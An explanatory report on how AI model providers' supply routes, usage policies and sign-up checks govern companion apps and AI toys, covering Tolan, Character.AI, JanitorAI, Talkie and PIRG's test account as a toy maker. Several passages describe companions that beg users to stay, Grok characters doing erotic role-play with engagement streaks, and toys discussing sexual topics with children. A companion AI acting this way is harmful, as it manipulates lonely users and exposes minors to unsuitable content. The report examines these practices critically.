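# How much control AI model providers have over companion apps built on their models

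## How does a companion app get its AI model and reach its users?

A companion app offers users a chatbot that acts as a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character in a continuing personal relationship. Replika, Character.AI and Talkie are among the best known, and AI toys put the same kind of chatbot into a doll or a stuffed animal. The replies come from a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Training such a model is expensive, so many companion apps run on one trained by another company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or China's MiniMax. That company does not usually write the characters or sign up the users, and in some arrangements it cannot know that the app exists. Its control over the app therefore depends a good deal on how the app's maker got the model.

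### The companies in the chain

A model provider trains a general-purpose model and offers it to others. The deployer, here the maker of the companion app or toy, builds a product on that model and offers it to users. Some deployers add little more than their own instructions, characters and interface to a model that someone else runs. People in the industry call such an app a wrapper. A deployer may deal with the provider directly or go through an intermediary, which resells or routes access to several providers' models. A deployer that runs a model itself usually rents the computers from a cloud host. Most users find and install the app through Apple's or Google's app store.

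The computer science paper *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides the supply chain into three broad parts: infrastructure (computers, data and tools), foundation models and downstream applications. It treats them as a network of components that depend on one another, and notes that an application may inherit the characteristics, weaknesses and biases of its underlying model. Companion app deployers also shape how the model behaves. A page of their instructions can make a general-purpose assistant play a jealous boyfriend.

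### What happens to one message

The deployer's server receives a user's message first, surrounds it with other text and passes it to the model. OpenAI's *How Tolan builds voice-first AI with GPT‑5.1* (2026), a promotional piece, describes this step in detail for a voice app in which people talk with an animated character. The deployer is Portola, and the model is OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

Suppose the user says, "I'm so excited for my trip this weekend." Portola's software generates questions whose answers would be useful, such as which trips the user has coming up. An OpenAI model turns the questions into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The software uses these embeddings to search a database of information it has stored about the user, and finds a plan to go camping with Steven in Yosemite.

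Next, the app's software assembles the text for the model: a summary of the conversation so far, the latest messages, a card describing the character's personality, the memories it has just found, guidance on tone, and live signals from the app. Developers call the deployer's standing instructions the system prompt, and users usually don't see them. The software sends the text to GPT-5.1 through an API, a paid connection between the deployer's software and the provider's model. The reply comes back the same way, and the app speaks it aloud. Afterwards the software saves anything worth remembering for later conversations. Every night it deletes trivia, such as the fact that the user drank coffee, and resolves contradictions.

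Because Portola rebuilds the bundle from scratch at every turn, the character's long-term memory of the user sits in Portola's database, outside OpenAI's model.

The user's own words are a small part of what a model receives. In one large part of Character.AI's service, a request is about 5,600 tokens long and the reply about 140, according to DigitalOcean, a cloud host the company uses. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so the request is about 4,000 words and the reply about 100. The default model at JanitorAI, a site for role-play with custom characters, can take in at most about 8,000 to 9,000 tokens, and JanitorAI's *JLLM Guides* warn users that older parts of a chat drop out once the chat exceeds that limit.

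This path determines what each company can see. The deployer can hold the most information, including the chat history, the account, the stored memories, and whatever age the user gave at sign-up. A provider that serves its model through an API receives the bundle for each turn. The character card alone would often show that the product is a companion, but the provider receives the user's age only if the deployer sends it or the user mentions it.

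A cloud host runs the machines that the text passes through, but it doesn't need to read the text. DigitalOcean's engineers, for example, needed to know which model Character.AI was running, how long the requests were and how fast the replies had to come.

Apple and Google handle an app's listing, updates and in-app payments, but its conversations do not pass through their app stores. For anything else, they rely on their own checks and on what the developer tells them. Since November 2026, Apple has been collecting declarations on whether an app contains a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026).

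Outside researchers often see only what users see, which is the character and its replies. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested how Replika responds to vulnerable people using custom software that operated a web browser and typed in the messages, because most companion apps give researchers no API.

### Four ways to get a model

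Tolan's developer, Portola, connects directly to OpenAI's API, and OpenAI handles every request to GPT-5.1. A provider in this position knows who its customer is and can cut off that customer's access. It also shapes the product by releasing new models. OpenAI reports that after Portola moved its characters to GPT-5.1, failures to recall a memory fell by 30% and the share of users who came back the next day rose by more than 20%. Portola's chief executive says the new model follows the character instructions more faithfully.

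The connection is much looser when there is an intermediary. JanitorAI's users can replace its free default model, JLLM, by following JanitorAI's *The Absolute Beginner's Guide to Using a Proxy with Janitor Part One*. They open a free account with an intermediary, OpenRouter, copy a key (in effect a long password) and paste it into JanitorAI's settings along with the name of the model they want. The guide's example is a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 50 free messages a day. Each message then goes from the user to JanitorAI's server, then to OpenRouter, then to whoever runs the model. Routeway, another intermediary, confirms in its help pages that messages go through JanitorAI's servers first. It says one common error occurs when those servers fail before the message reaches Routeway.

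In this arrangement the user holds the account, not the deployer, and JanitorAI doesn't need a contract with DeepSeek. If OpenRouter refused or cut off an account holder, that would affect one person among a great many. A follow-up JanitorAI guide explains how to skip OpenRouter and pay DeepSeek directly, again with the user's own key. OpenRouter can at least tell which app much of its traffic comes from, because it ranks apps by token use. Its *Roleplay Rankings* (2026) puts JanitorAI first with 31.2 billion tokens, about half the total for the 18 apps listed.

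JanitorAI calls JLLM its own model and does not name a base model or an outside provider in its guides. A user who reads the guides therefore cannot tell whether another company's rules apply to the conversation.

Character.AI runs open-weight models, which anyone can download and use on their own computers. Its founders originally wanted to build everything themselves, from the model to the app. In August 2024 the company announced that it would make greater use of other companies' models alongside its own, in a statement quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog. Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reports that Character.AI's next chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company had given up its founders' ambition of building artificial general intelligence and relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama.

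By January 2026 one of Character.AI's models was Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Character.AI had been downloading the files, about 240 gigabytes, from the public model library Hugging Face and running them on processors rented from DigitalOcean under a multi-year agreement worth at least $10 million a year. It can run the model without sending any messages to Alibaba, and Alibaba cannot switch the model off, though the licence on an open-weight model may still set conditions. Character.AI has only partly disclosed which models it uses. DigitalOcean mentions Qwen, Mistral "and more", and says in a separate announcement that Character.AI also uses proprietary models. The same announcement reports over a billion queries a day, which is 50 or more for each of the roughly 20 million users that DigitalOcean says the service has, although some of the queries may be background work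 by the software.

MiniMax owns both the model and the app, so it needs no outside provider. Its share prospectus states that its own models power Talkie and the app's Chinese counterpart, Xingye, as well as a platform on which outside developers can build. MiniMax is thus a deployer in one business and a model provider in another. This is hard to see from the outside because the app appears under different company names. SUBSUP, a MiniMax subsidiary in Singapore, operates Talkie, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026), while Juneja and Lomidze list the app under a third name, Zeg.ai. No separate provider can object to what the characters do, so pressure has to come from regulators, courts, the press or app stores, as it did when Apple removed Talkie from its App Store in November 2026.

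### How many people use these apps

The most widely quoted figures come from Appfigures, which tracks the app stores. Tech Times UK reports that Appfigures counted 220 million downloads of companion apps from Apple's and Google's stores by July 2025. Of these, 60 million came in the first half of that year, 88% more than a year earlier. Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025) reports that Appfigures estimated revenue for the same six months at $82 million and counted 337 apps earning money, 128 of them launched that year. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* reports that researchers at the University of Washington and Georgetown University found almost 500 companion apps in the stores.

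Download counts overstate how many people use companion apps. Juneja and Lomidze cite figures of over 30.7 million downloads for Replika but only about 542,000 monthly users, which is under 2% of downloads. App store data also leave out people who use companions through a website, as those following JanitorAI's guides do. Companies also disagree about which apps count as companions. Anand told Wired that Character.AI is mainly a role-play app and that role-play apps are different from companions, so a count based on companies' own descriptions would leave out one of the largest apps.

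Tolan had more than 200,000 monthly users in January 2026. Talkie had roughly 11 million in October 2026 across its app and website, according to *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Talkie and Xingye together brought in over 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024, and their users spend more than 70 minutes a day on them on average, according to company documents that Prokerala mentions. Tolan is much smaller than Talkie and Character.AI, neither of which depends mainly on an outside provider's API. Nobody has published a count of apps by supply route, so it is unknown how many of the hundreds of smaller apps depend mainly on one.

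### Where a company could step in

Companies can exercise control at six points along the chain, but no company controls all six on any supply route.

- Admission: a provider or intermediary decides who gets an account and a key, and what it asks beforehand.
- Contract: the provider's usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model. For downloaded models the licence takes its place.
- Model behaviour: whoever trains the model influences what it will refuse to write. A deployer can push against this with its system prompt or, if it holds the files, with further training.
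- Monitoring: any company whose servers handle the text can check it, for instance with a moderation classifier, a separate program that labels messages as breaking a rule or not.
- Termination: a provider or intermediary can disable a key, and a cloud host can stop renting out its machines. Nobody can recall a model that a deployer has already downloaded.
- Store listing: Apple and Google decide whether to carry an app and what age rating to show. Their decisions do not reach a companion that runs on a website.

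## What do model providers' rules require of companion apps?

A deployer that uses a model through an API accepts the provider's usage policy. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) counted 127 distinct restrictions across the policies of 30 developers. The developers differed widely in what they restricted and rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules.

Providers' rules still differ widely. Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all forbid erotic companions, while OpenAI and Mistral have no written rule against them as long as they involve only adults. None of these providers has a rule for companion apps as a category; the closest is DeepSeek's ban on "sexual chatbots". Otherwise, deployers have to work out what is allowed from general rules on sexual content, children, manipulation and deception.

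### Where the rules are and whom they cover

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026 and apply to all its services. OpenAI says the new version clarifies its protections for children and teenagers. Little has changed for companion apps. The rule most relevant to them, a ban on "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", already appeared in an earlier list on an OpenAI page about child exploitation. The new version also requires intermediaries to get OpenAI's approval.

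Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, covers customers who use its Claude models directly, through a cloud provider or through an authorised reseller. It also covers the end users of any product built on Claude. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) contain its age rule and require developers to follow its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which deals with content.

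xAI, the maker of Grok, now contracts under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI (2026) applies one acceptable use policy to consumers, developers and businesses. DeepSeek (2026) puts its rules of conduct in its general terms of use, and DeepSeek (2025), the terms for its API, binds developers to them.

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) has the narrowest scope. It covers only products on Mistral's own platform, not the company's open models or anything that runs on a customer's or partner's computers. Character.AI, which runs a Mistral model on rented processors, is therefore outside the policy.

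### Friendship between an adult and a chatbot

None of the six providers prohibits non-sexual companion apps for adults. Anthropic says its rules do not categorically exclude any industry or line of business. Difficulties arise from specific things a good companion does, such as noticing the user's mood or asking about their health.

Anthropic forbids systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is in a section on surveillance, which exempts consumer apps where the user has opted in. A deployer whose companion app uses Claude to track a user's mood would therefore be wise to get the user's consent first. OpenAI bans inferring emotions only in workplaces and schools.

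Health is a harder topic for companion apps to avoid. Mistral AI forbids customers to offer "any form of health-related guidance" without proper qualification. Read literally, this would stop a companion from suggesting an earlier bedtime. Anthropic exempts general wellness content on sleep or stress, but requires a qualified person to review any assessment or treatment of a mental health condition before it reaches the user. Such review is hardly possible in a live chat, so a Claude-based companion can talk about a bad week but cannot act as a therapist. OpenAI requires a licensed professional to be involved in tailored advice that needs a licence. It also forbids developers to state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials, so a "licensed therapist" character may break this rule even if the app presents it as role-play.

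SpaceXSI forbids customers to use its service to develop products that compete with it, "directly or indirectly". Because SpaceXSI sells its own companions inside Grok, a companion app built on Grok might breach this rule even if it follows every other rule. But SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses expressly let customers build the model into their own products and offer them to the public, which is hard to reconcile with the ban when the product is a companion app.

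Google's 2026 terms restrict the Gemini API to professional or business purposes, "not for consumer use". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) did not include this sentence. The restriction does not stop a company from selling a companion app to consumers, but it does seem to bar JanitorAI users from using their own API keys for private entertainment.

### Erotic chat

Anthropic has the most explicit ban on sexual content. Nobody may use Claude to depict sex acts, to generate content about sexual fetishes or fantasies, or to "engage in erotic chats". The ban applies to every user and every use, so a deployer cannot get around it by verifying that its customers are adults. Anthropic does not define an erotic chat. A companion playing a romantic partner can probably say good night with a kiss, but the rules don't specify when flirtation becomes erotic.

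Google bans sexually explicit content, such as material created for pornography or sexual gratification. It may make exceptions for artistic, educational, documentary or scientific reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. A role-play app could argue that its stories are fiction and therefore art, but Google decides whether to grant an exception. DeepSeek bans any content or chatbot that is "pornographic, obscene, or sexually explicit".

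The other three have no general ban on erotica for adults:

- OpenAI forbids sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, the sexualisation of anyone under 18 and the exposure of minors to sexual content.
- SpaceXSI forbids the sexualisation of children, the undressing of real people in images, and pornographic depictions of people's likenesses. The last of these would matter to an app with celebrity characters.
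- Mistral AI forbids child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

The gap in SpaceXSI's rules is consistent with its own products. Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that rates media and technology for families, found in January that Grok's companion characters engaged in uncensored erotic role-play. A company that sells erotic role-play has little reason to forbid its customers from selling it too, except to limit competition.

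OpenAI's and SpaceXSI's policies don't ban erotic apps, but neither promises to keep allowing them, so deployers have limited security. OpenAI can withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. SpaceXSI can end a business contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. A model may also refuse to write what the policy allows.

### Users under 18

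Every provider bans the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children. They disagree on whether children may use products built on their models at all.

Google bars developers from using the Gemini API in any app that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" people under 18, with no exception for parental consent. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) already had this clause in the same words. The clause can cover an app that is meant for adults and carries an adult age rating if the app is still likely to attract teenagers, as a free app with cartoon characters probably would. Google neither defines "likely" in these terms nor prescribes a method of age assurance, so the developer has to judge how strict its age check must be.

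Anthropic restricts its own consumer apps to adults but allows other companies to serve minors with its models. They must follow additional guidelines, in which Anthropic lists measures such as:

- age verification
- filtering of harmful content
- monitoring and reporting of problems
- advice for young users on safe use of the product.

Companies whose apps serve minors should use a child-safety system prompt if Anthropic supplies one. They must comply with child protection and privacy laws, and should state publicly that they do. Anthropic says it will audit them periodically.

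The usage policy makes the guidelines compulsory, but the guidelines mostly use the word "should" and describe the technical measures as ones that developers "may" include. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* likewise calls them "a range of possible measures". A company with a high rate of violations may first be asked to adopt the measures, and it risks losing its account if it refuses or the violations continue. A teen companion app with a weak age check would therefore not necessarily be in breach at launch.

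OpenAI also permits products for minors. Its rules forbid developers to expose minors to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content, promote unhealthy dieting to them, shame their bodies, or promote dangerous challenges or age-restricted goods to them. The rules also forbid "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", which could refer to the age of the user or of the character. The phrase appears under a heading about teenagers' use of the products, which suggests it means the user. If so, a 15-year-old could not roleplay fighting a dragon if the fight counted as violent, and developers would have to guess how much fantasy combat OpenAI allows.

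OpenAI's services agreement, as it stood in June 2025, forbade customers to let minors use its services without a parent's or guardian's consent. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* had the same rule and also banned customers from sending OpenAI any personal information about children under 13. The corresponding clause in the 2025 agreement mentions only consent. The difference matters for toys, because a six-year-old talking to a teddy bear will eventually tell it their name, school and where they live.

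DeepSeek's terms let people under 18 use its service with a guardian's consent, but bar developers from creating a chatbot "designed to specifically appeal to or present a persona of" someone under 18, or under "the minimum age required in your country". The ban on underage personas applies even when every user is an adult, so a schoolgirl character would break it even without sexual content. Because the rule also mentions a country's minimum age, a developer in a country that sets it at 13 could argue that the terms allow a companion for 15-year-olds, although "under the age of 18" is the more natural limit.

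The usage policies of SpaceXSI and Mistral AI set no minimum age for a deployer's users. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* and Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* require parental permission for minors, but these consumer terms govern the companies' own apps. Under Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025), business customers must report content that is "dangerous for minors", which presupposes that someone is looking for it.

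### Emotional manipulation

Suppose a user says they are going to bed, and the companion replies that it will be lonely and begs them to stay. The deployer wrote the character to do this, and earns more when people stay longer.

OpenAI's rule fits the case best. It prohibits using its services "to manipulate or deceive people" or to exploit people's vulnerabilities. This wording is broad enough to cover the begging, especially if the user is lonely. But OpenAI gives no such example and does not say when a character's ordinary emotional language becomes manipulation.

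Anthropic has two relevant rules, both narrower. One forbids products that use manipulative or deceptive techniques "to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". The begging might meet that description, though a deployer would reply that the user can still close the app. The other forbids deceptive techniques that aim to cause emotional harm. This rule probably doesn't cover the begging, because a deployer that wants longer sessions does not intend harm, even if harm is foreseeable.

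Google, SpaceXSI and Mistral AI mainly address fraud, impersonation and misleading claims, but an app can put emotional pressure on users without any of these. DeepSeek has a much broader rule, which forbids chatbots that may "distress, embarrass or upset another". Read literally, this would prohibit sad stories and characters who end a relationship. DeepSeek presumably doesn't intend to enforce the rule literally, but deployers cannot tell which parts it does intend to enforce.

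Common Sense Media also found that Grok's companions had relationship levels, "streaks" that unlocked special clothing, and push notifications that continued sexual scenarios. None of the six usage policies has a specific rule about such features, emotional dependence, or how long a user spends in the app. Most of the providers explicitly forbid encouraging or facilitating self-harm, but none of the six policies requires a companion to recognise a suicidal user or suggest a crisis line.

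### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Anthropic is the only one of the six providers to set a specific minimum for how chatbots disclose that they are AI. Any chatbot that talks to the public must do so at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface, though the deployer doesn't have to say that the model is Claude. Anthropic also forbids fake personas that convince people they are dealing with a human, but exempts clearly disclosed fiction. A companion can therefore have an invented childhood and job if the app has made clear that it is an AI.

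DeepSeek requires anyone who publishes or disseminates its model's output to label it as AI-generated. A newer version of its API terms, the *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), requires developers to disclose this clearly to their end users. SpaceXSI prohibits customers from "not being transparent regarding your use of AI" and from presenting output as human-made, but doesn't specify when or how to tell the user.

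Google's ban is narrower and covers claims, made with intent to deceive, that a human alone created the content. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit deceit and impersonation but include no general duty to disclose. Its *Service terms* (2026) do include a specific duty for Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Customers who use it must disclose that the speech is AI-generated and must make their own users do the same. This could apply to a talking companion or toy, but only if its voice comes from that feature. Mistral AI bans impersonation and deliberately deceptive content, but its usage policy includes no duty to disclose.

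These differences matter most when a user sincerely asks a character whether it is human. Answering yes would clearly be a problem under Anthropic's and SpaceXSI's rules. Under Google's, OpenAI's and Mistral AI's rules, the deployer could argue that the reply was part of the story, and the outcome would depend on whether the provider saw an intention to deceive.

### Four invented apps

The table applies the rules to four hypothetical products. The first is a non-sexual friend for adults, who confirm their age by ticking a box. The second is an erotic partner with fictional adult characters and a strict age check. The third is a non-sexual companion for 15-year-olds, and the fourth is a talking toy for six-year-olds. Both require parental consent. All four products identify themselves as AI and comply with the law. "No ban" means that no rule in the usage policy or the terms discussed above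 prohibits the product, but it does not guarantee access. "Unclear" means that the text supports more than one answer or does not address the question.

| Provider | Adult friend | Erotic adult partner | Companion for 15-year-olds | Toy for 6-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No ban | No ban | No ban, but no sexual or violent role-play | Unclear: no rule on toys, and doubt about young children's data |
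| Anthropic | No ban | Ban | No ban, with extra safeguards | No ban, with extra safeguards |
| Google | Unclear: depends on whether minors are likely to use it | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| SpaceXSI | Unclear: may count as a competing product | Unclear: same reason; no ban on adult erotica | Unclear: no age rule for a deployer's users | Unclear: no age rule for a deployer's users |
| Mistral AI | No ban | No ban | Unclear: no age rule in the usage policy | Unclear: no age rule in the usage policy |
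| DeepSeek | No ban | Ban | Probably a ban | Ban |

Which provider is strictest depends on the product. Anthropic prohibits the erotic partner but gives the toy the clearest route to approval of the six providers. OpenAI's written rules permit the erotic partner, but it is somewhat unclear whether they permit the toy. Google is strict on both, and its age rule may rule out even the adult friend, because a 14-year-old can easily get past a tick-box age check.

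A deployer choosing a provider for the toy would find that two ban it, three have unclear policies, and one allows it under conditions. A deployer that wanted the fewest written duties would have reason to prefer a provider that hasn't addressed such toys over Anthropic, which has, so gaps in a provider's policy can attract the deployers whose products most need rules.

### Who has to apply the rules

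All these contracts leave much of the daily work to the deployer. DeepSeek's API terms describe its models as "neutral, basic model technology services" that cannot determine what a product is for, and make the developer responsible for managing its users' behaviour. The April 2026 version also makes the developer liable for DeepSeek's losses when those users break the rules. SpaceXSI holds business customers liable for everything their end users do and requires them to bind those users to terms at least as protective as its own. OpenAI's guide *Build with child safety in mind* says developers are responsible for their users' compliance with the law.

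Anthropic justifies this division by saying that the developer controls the product's design, audience and flow of content, and so is "best positioned" to deal with the risks of its own app. OpenAI used the same phrase in March 2026 when it published optional teen-safety policies, which it called a starting point for developers to adapt. The argument has some merit, since the developer usually knows the user's stated age and the provider often doesn't. But the division also lets the developer interpret words such as "manipulate" and "likely to be accessed", even though it would lose customers by reading them strictly.

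Google's API has adjustable filters for harmful content. In its 2025 terms, Google told developers to lower them only "if necessary and appropriate" for their use. The 2026 terms make developers responsible for deciding which settings are necessary and appropriate, but Google still reserves the right to review apps that use looser settings.

The six policies provide for sanctions ranging from a warning to loss of the account, and OpenAI's allows appeals. They offer little of the transparency that Klyman found lacking in 2024. None gives the number of developers the company has warned or cut off, or how many of those developers ran companion apps.

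## Do model providers check developers before granting access?

Most of the large American model providers let a developer open an account with an email address and a credit card, and few ask what the developer plans to build. OpenAI used to be much stricter. In 2021 developers needed its approval before launching each app, and its early rules did not allow open-ended chatbots.

### How OpenAI reviewed apps, and why it stopped

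The early reviews covered apps built on GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. OpenAI judged each app individually, and developers had to submit theirs to find out whether it would be allowed, according to Packt's *Understanding use case guidelines*, a section of a handbook for GPT-3 developers. The changelog in OpenAI's usage policies dates the detailed case-by-case requirements to March 12, 2021.

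A companion app would have struggled to pass. An undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI?*, says it isn't allowed, citing the risks of "people becoming attached", misuse, and conversations straying into medical or legal advice. A reply in *Safety guidance*, a forum thread about chatbots and children, also calls open-ended chatbots "a disallowed use case".

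A reply in the thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* explains that OpenAI did allow chatbots with "a clear business or user-value purpose". It lists the dangers OpenAI had in mind, including false health information and encouragement of self-harm or violence. In one post, a developer complained that a rule change had disqualified their app halfway through development. Another post objected to a ban on "non-platonic responses" and suggested that OpenAI only wanted to avoid bad publicity.

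So OpenAI once treated users' attachment to a chatbot as a reason to refuse an app, whereas its current usage policies have no specific rule on emotional dependence. The changelog doesn't record when the ban on open-ended chatbots ended, but it does show how OpenAI dismantled the review:

- On March 9, 2022, OpenAI reorganised its guidelines under the name "App Review", and in June it sorted apps into categories with requirements for each.
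- On October 25, 2022, it stopped making developers wait for approval after they submitted an app, as long as the app complied with its policies.
- On November 9, 2022, it stopped requiring developers to register their apps. It would look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods" instead.

OpenAI removed the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021, saying that progress with safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021).

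OpenAI's review had become light by the end. The registration form asked for a description of about two sentences and a link to a screen recording of less than two minutes. Developers could launch immediately after sending the form, provided their app followed the rules and sent OpenAI end-user IDs, which are codes that distinguish an app's users from one another. A developer in the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process* called the October version, which lasted 15 days, "a sort of self-assessment".

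The thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI* quotes OpenAI as saying it ended registration because monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". This is plausible for misuse that is visible in the text, such as spam, but less convincing when the problem is who the users are. A talking toy and a children's author may send OpenAI similar requests for bedtime stories, and OpenAI could distinguish them by asking one question at sign-up.

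### PIRG signs up as a toy maker

In March 2026 R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich of the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*. They had tried to get developer access for a company called "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", as da Costa reports in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Most providers asked them to give an email address and a credit card, and to tick a box accepting the terms.

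Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, reports that of the five providers tested (OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic), only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. NBC News's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (2026) reports the same result but leaves out Meta. PIRG then built a chatbot that behaved like a teddy bear for children on OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

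The result is most awkward for Google, because it bans products for under-18s but gave access to a customer with "Toy" in its name. The customer built a product that would break Google's terms if it went on sale. Opening an account to build a children's product did not break OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules. But the name was the only information OpenAI collected at sign-up that suggested this customer was making something for children.

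Developers can also easily miss Anthropic's question. NBC News found that developers who describe themselves as "individuals" rather than "organizations" never see the extra guidelines for products serving minors. Someone who starts making toys at home could therefore sign up as an individual and never learn about the guidelines, even though they are compulsory.

PIRG's bear was a simulation, so the test doesn't show whether any of the providers would have noticed a real toy after sign-up. In its reply to the report, OpenAI relied on enforcement at that stage. A spokesperson said that the company's rules apply to every developer using the API, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers to help prevent people from using its services to harm minors. The spokesperson did not explain why OpenAI doesn't ask about children at sign-up.

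Anthropic told NBC News that it keeps minors off its own apps because young people are at higher risk of harm from chatbots, and it pointed to its rules for developers. Google and xAI did not reply to NBC News.

Cross objects that the providers' rules for their own chatbots are inconsistent with their rules for developers. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots but let an unvetted developer with a credit card build a children's product on the same technology. Faye Park, PIRG's national president, made the same argument in a campaign email, WISPIRG's *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?* (2026). A provider could answer that a deployer can make a model safer for children than the provider's own chatbot, for example by restricting its topics. That is a fair reply if the deployer is competent, but the providers don't check whether it is.

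### Toys that claim to use leading models

PIRG also searched for AI toys on sale online. It found over 20 marketed as using OpenAI's models and five marketed as using Google's. Others were marketed as running at least partly on models from Anthropic or xAI.

These are counts of advertising claims, which may be false. NBC News notes that some of the toys' listings misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both OpenAI's and Google's systems. A toy maker has an obvious reason to put a famous name on the box, and a parent would have trouble detecting a cheaper model inside. The counts would also leave out toys that use a leading model without advertising it.

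Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026) describes a January 2026 letter to six AI toy makers, including Mattel, Miko and FoloToy. The signatories, 67 advocacy organisations and 42 individuals, complained that companies were not open enough about which models they used or how they had designed and tested their toys.

Providers may not know which products use their models. After PIRG tested a toy rabbit made by Alilo, OpenAI said that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain, as Ars Technica reported in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Either the toy did not use OpenAI's models, or it used them through another company's account. In the second case, a register of apps like the one OpenAI abolished in 2022 would have helped only if the account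 holder had listed the toy.

### Whom providers still vet

Providers still individually check customers who want something the standard account does not offer. Anthropic, for example, runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. Real-time safeguards on its models may block some requests in these fields, including legitimate ones, such as those of a security researcher testing a client's network. Researchers who meet the relevant programme's criteria can apply for access with adjusted safeguards.

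This kind of vetting works because safeguards block certain uses by default. Researchers who don't apply remain subject to those safeguards, so the people Anthropic most wants to know about have a reason to apply. Most makers of companion apps have no such reason, because they can already build their product with an ordinary account. Makers of erotic companions would have a reason, since Anthropic forbids those apps, but it has no verification programme for them.

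OpenAI has a similar arrangement for exceptions to its usage policies. It reviews the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply, and its approval covers only that partner and that use. This is close to the review that every GPT-3 developer once faced. OpenAI's main example of a partner that might now get an exception is a national security agency.

Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required approval for intermediary services that give others direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) notes that an app that only uses a model to power its own features does not need approval under this rule, so an ordinary companion app is exempt from it.

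*OpenAI"招安"孙宇晨* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes what OpenAI expects from approved intermediaries. They must maintain safeguards consistent with OpenAI's own, investigate possible violations and act on them, and coordinate enforcement so that a customer banned by one intermediary cannot move to another. OpenAI reasons that some protection is trained into the model and stays with it, but the rest depends on the systems and people around the model. An intermediary can leave out those systems and people. For example, b.ai, an intermediary discussed in the article, lets customers log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously, which makes it difficult to investigate them.

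The article also suggests that OpenAI has a commercial motive, which is to recover revenue lost to intermediaries that buy access through pools of cheap accounts and resell it at 5% to 30% of OpenAI's price.

The new rule should make it harder for a banned companion app deployer to return through an intermediary. But its requirement of consistency with OpenAI's own safeguards would not obviously oblige an intermediary to ask whether a customer is making a toy, because OpenAI didn't ask in PIRG's test.

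The rule is also unclear about apps whose users bring their own API keys, as many JanitorAI users do. Such an app uses the model for its own characters, which suggests it is exempt, but it also connects third parties to a model through their own accounts. Developers were already asking OpenAI about these apps when it ended registration in 2022, and one developer replied that the question had come up on the forum before without a definitive answer.

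Anthropic's recent tightening, an update that took effect on November 12, 2026, clarifies which people and businesses fall under its regional restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). A check of this kind shows where a customer is based and perhaps who owns it, but not what its chatbot is like.

### The Mattel partnership

Mattel, the maker of Barbie and the largest toy company to work with OpenAI, partnered with it directly rather than signing up through the self-service page. Mattel announced the partnership in June 2025 to create "AI-powered products and experiences" based on its brands. The National (2025) reported that by December Mattel had delayed its plans.

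In a letter of January 29, 2026, California State Senator Stephen Padilla asked the chief executives of the two companies seven questions, including what ages the first products were for, whether any would act as friends or companions, how the companies would test them, and whether regulators could see them before they went on sale. The letter also mentioned Padilla's bill for a four-year moratorium on toys with AI chatbots. In November 2026, toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* reported that California would pause sales of such toys for under-16s from January 1.

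A negotiated deal lets OpenAI ask all these questions before any child uses the product. It does not inform the public, which is why Padilla needed to write. Padilla knew whom to write to, but nobody outside the companies can send such a letter about a toy whose maker signed up with a credit card and never announced which model it uses.

### What a check at sign-up can establish

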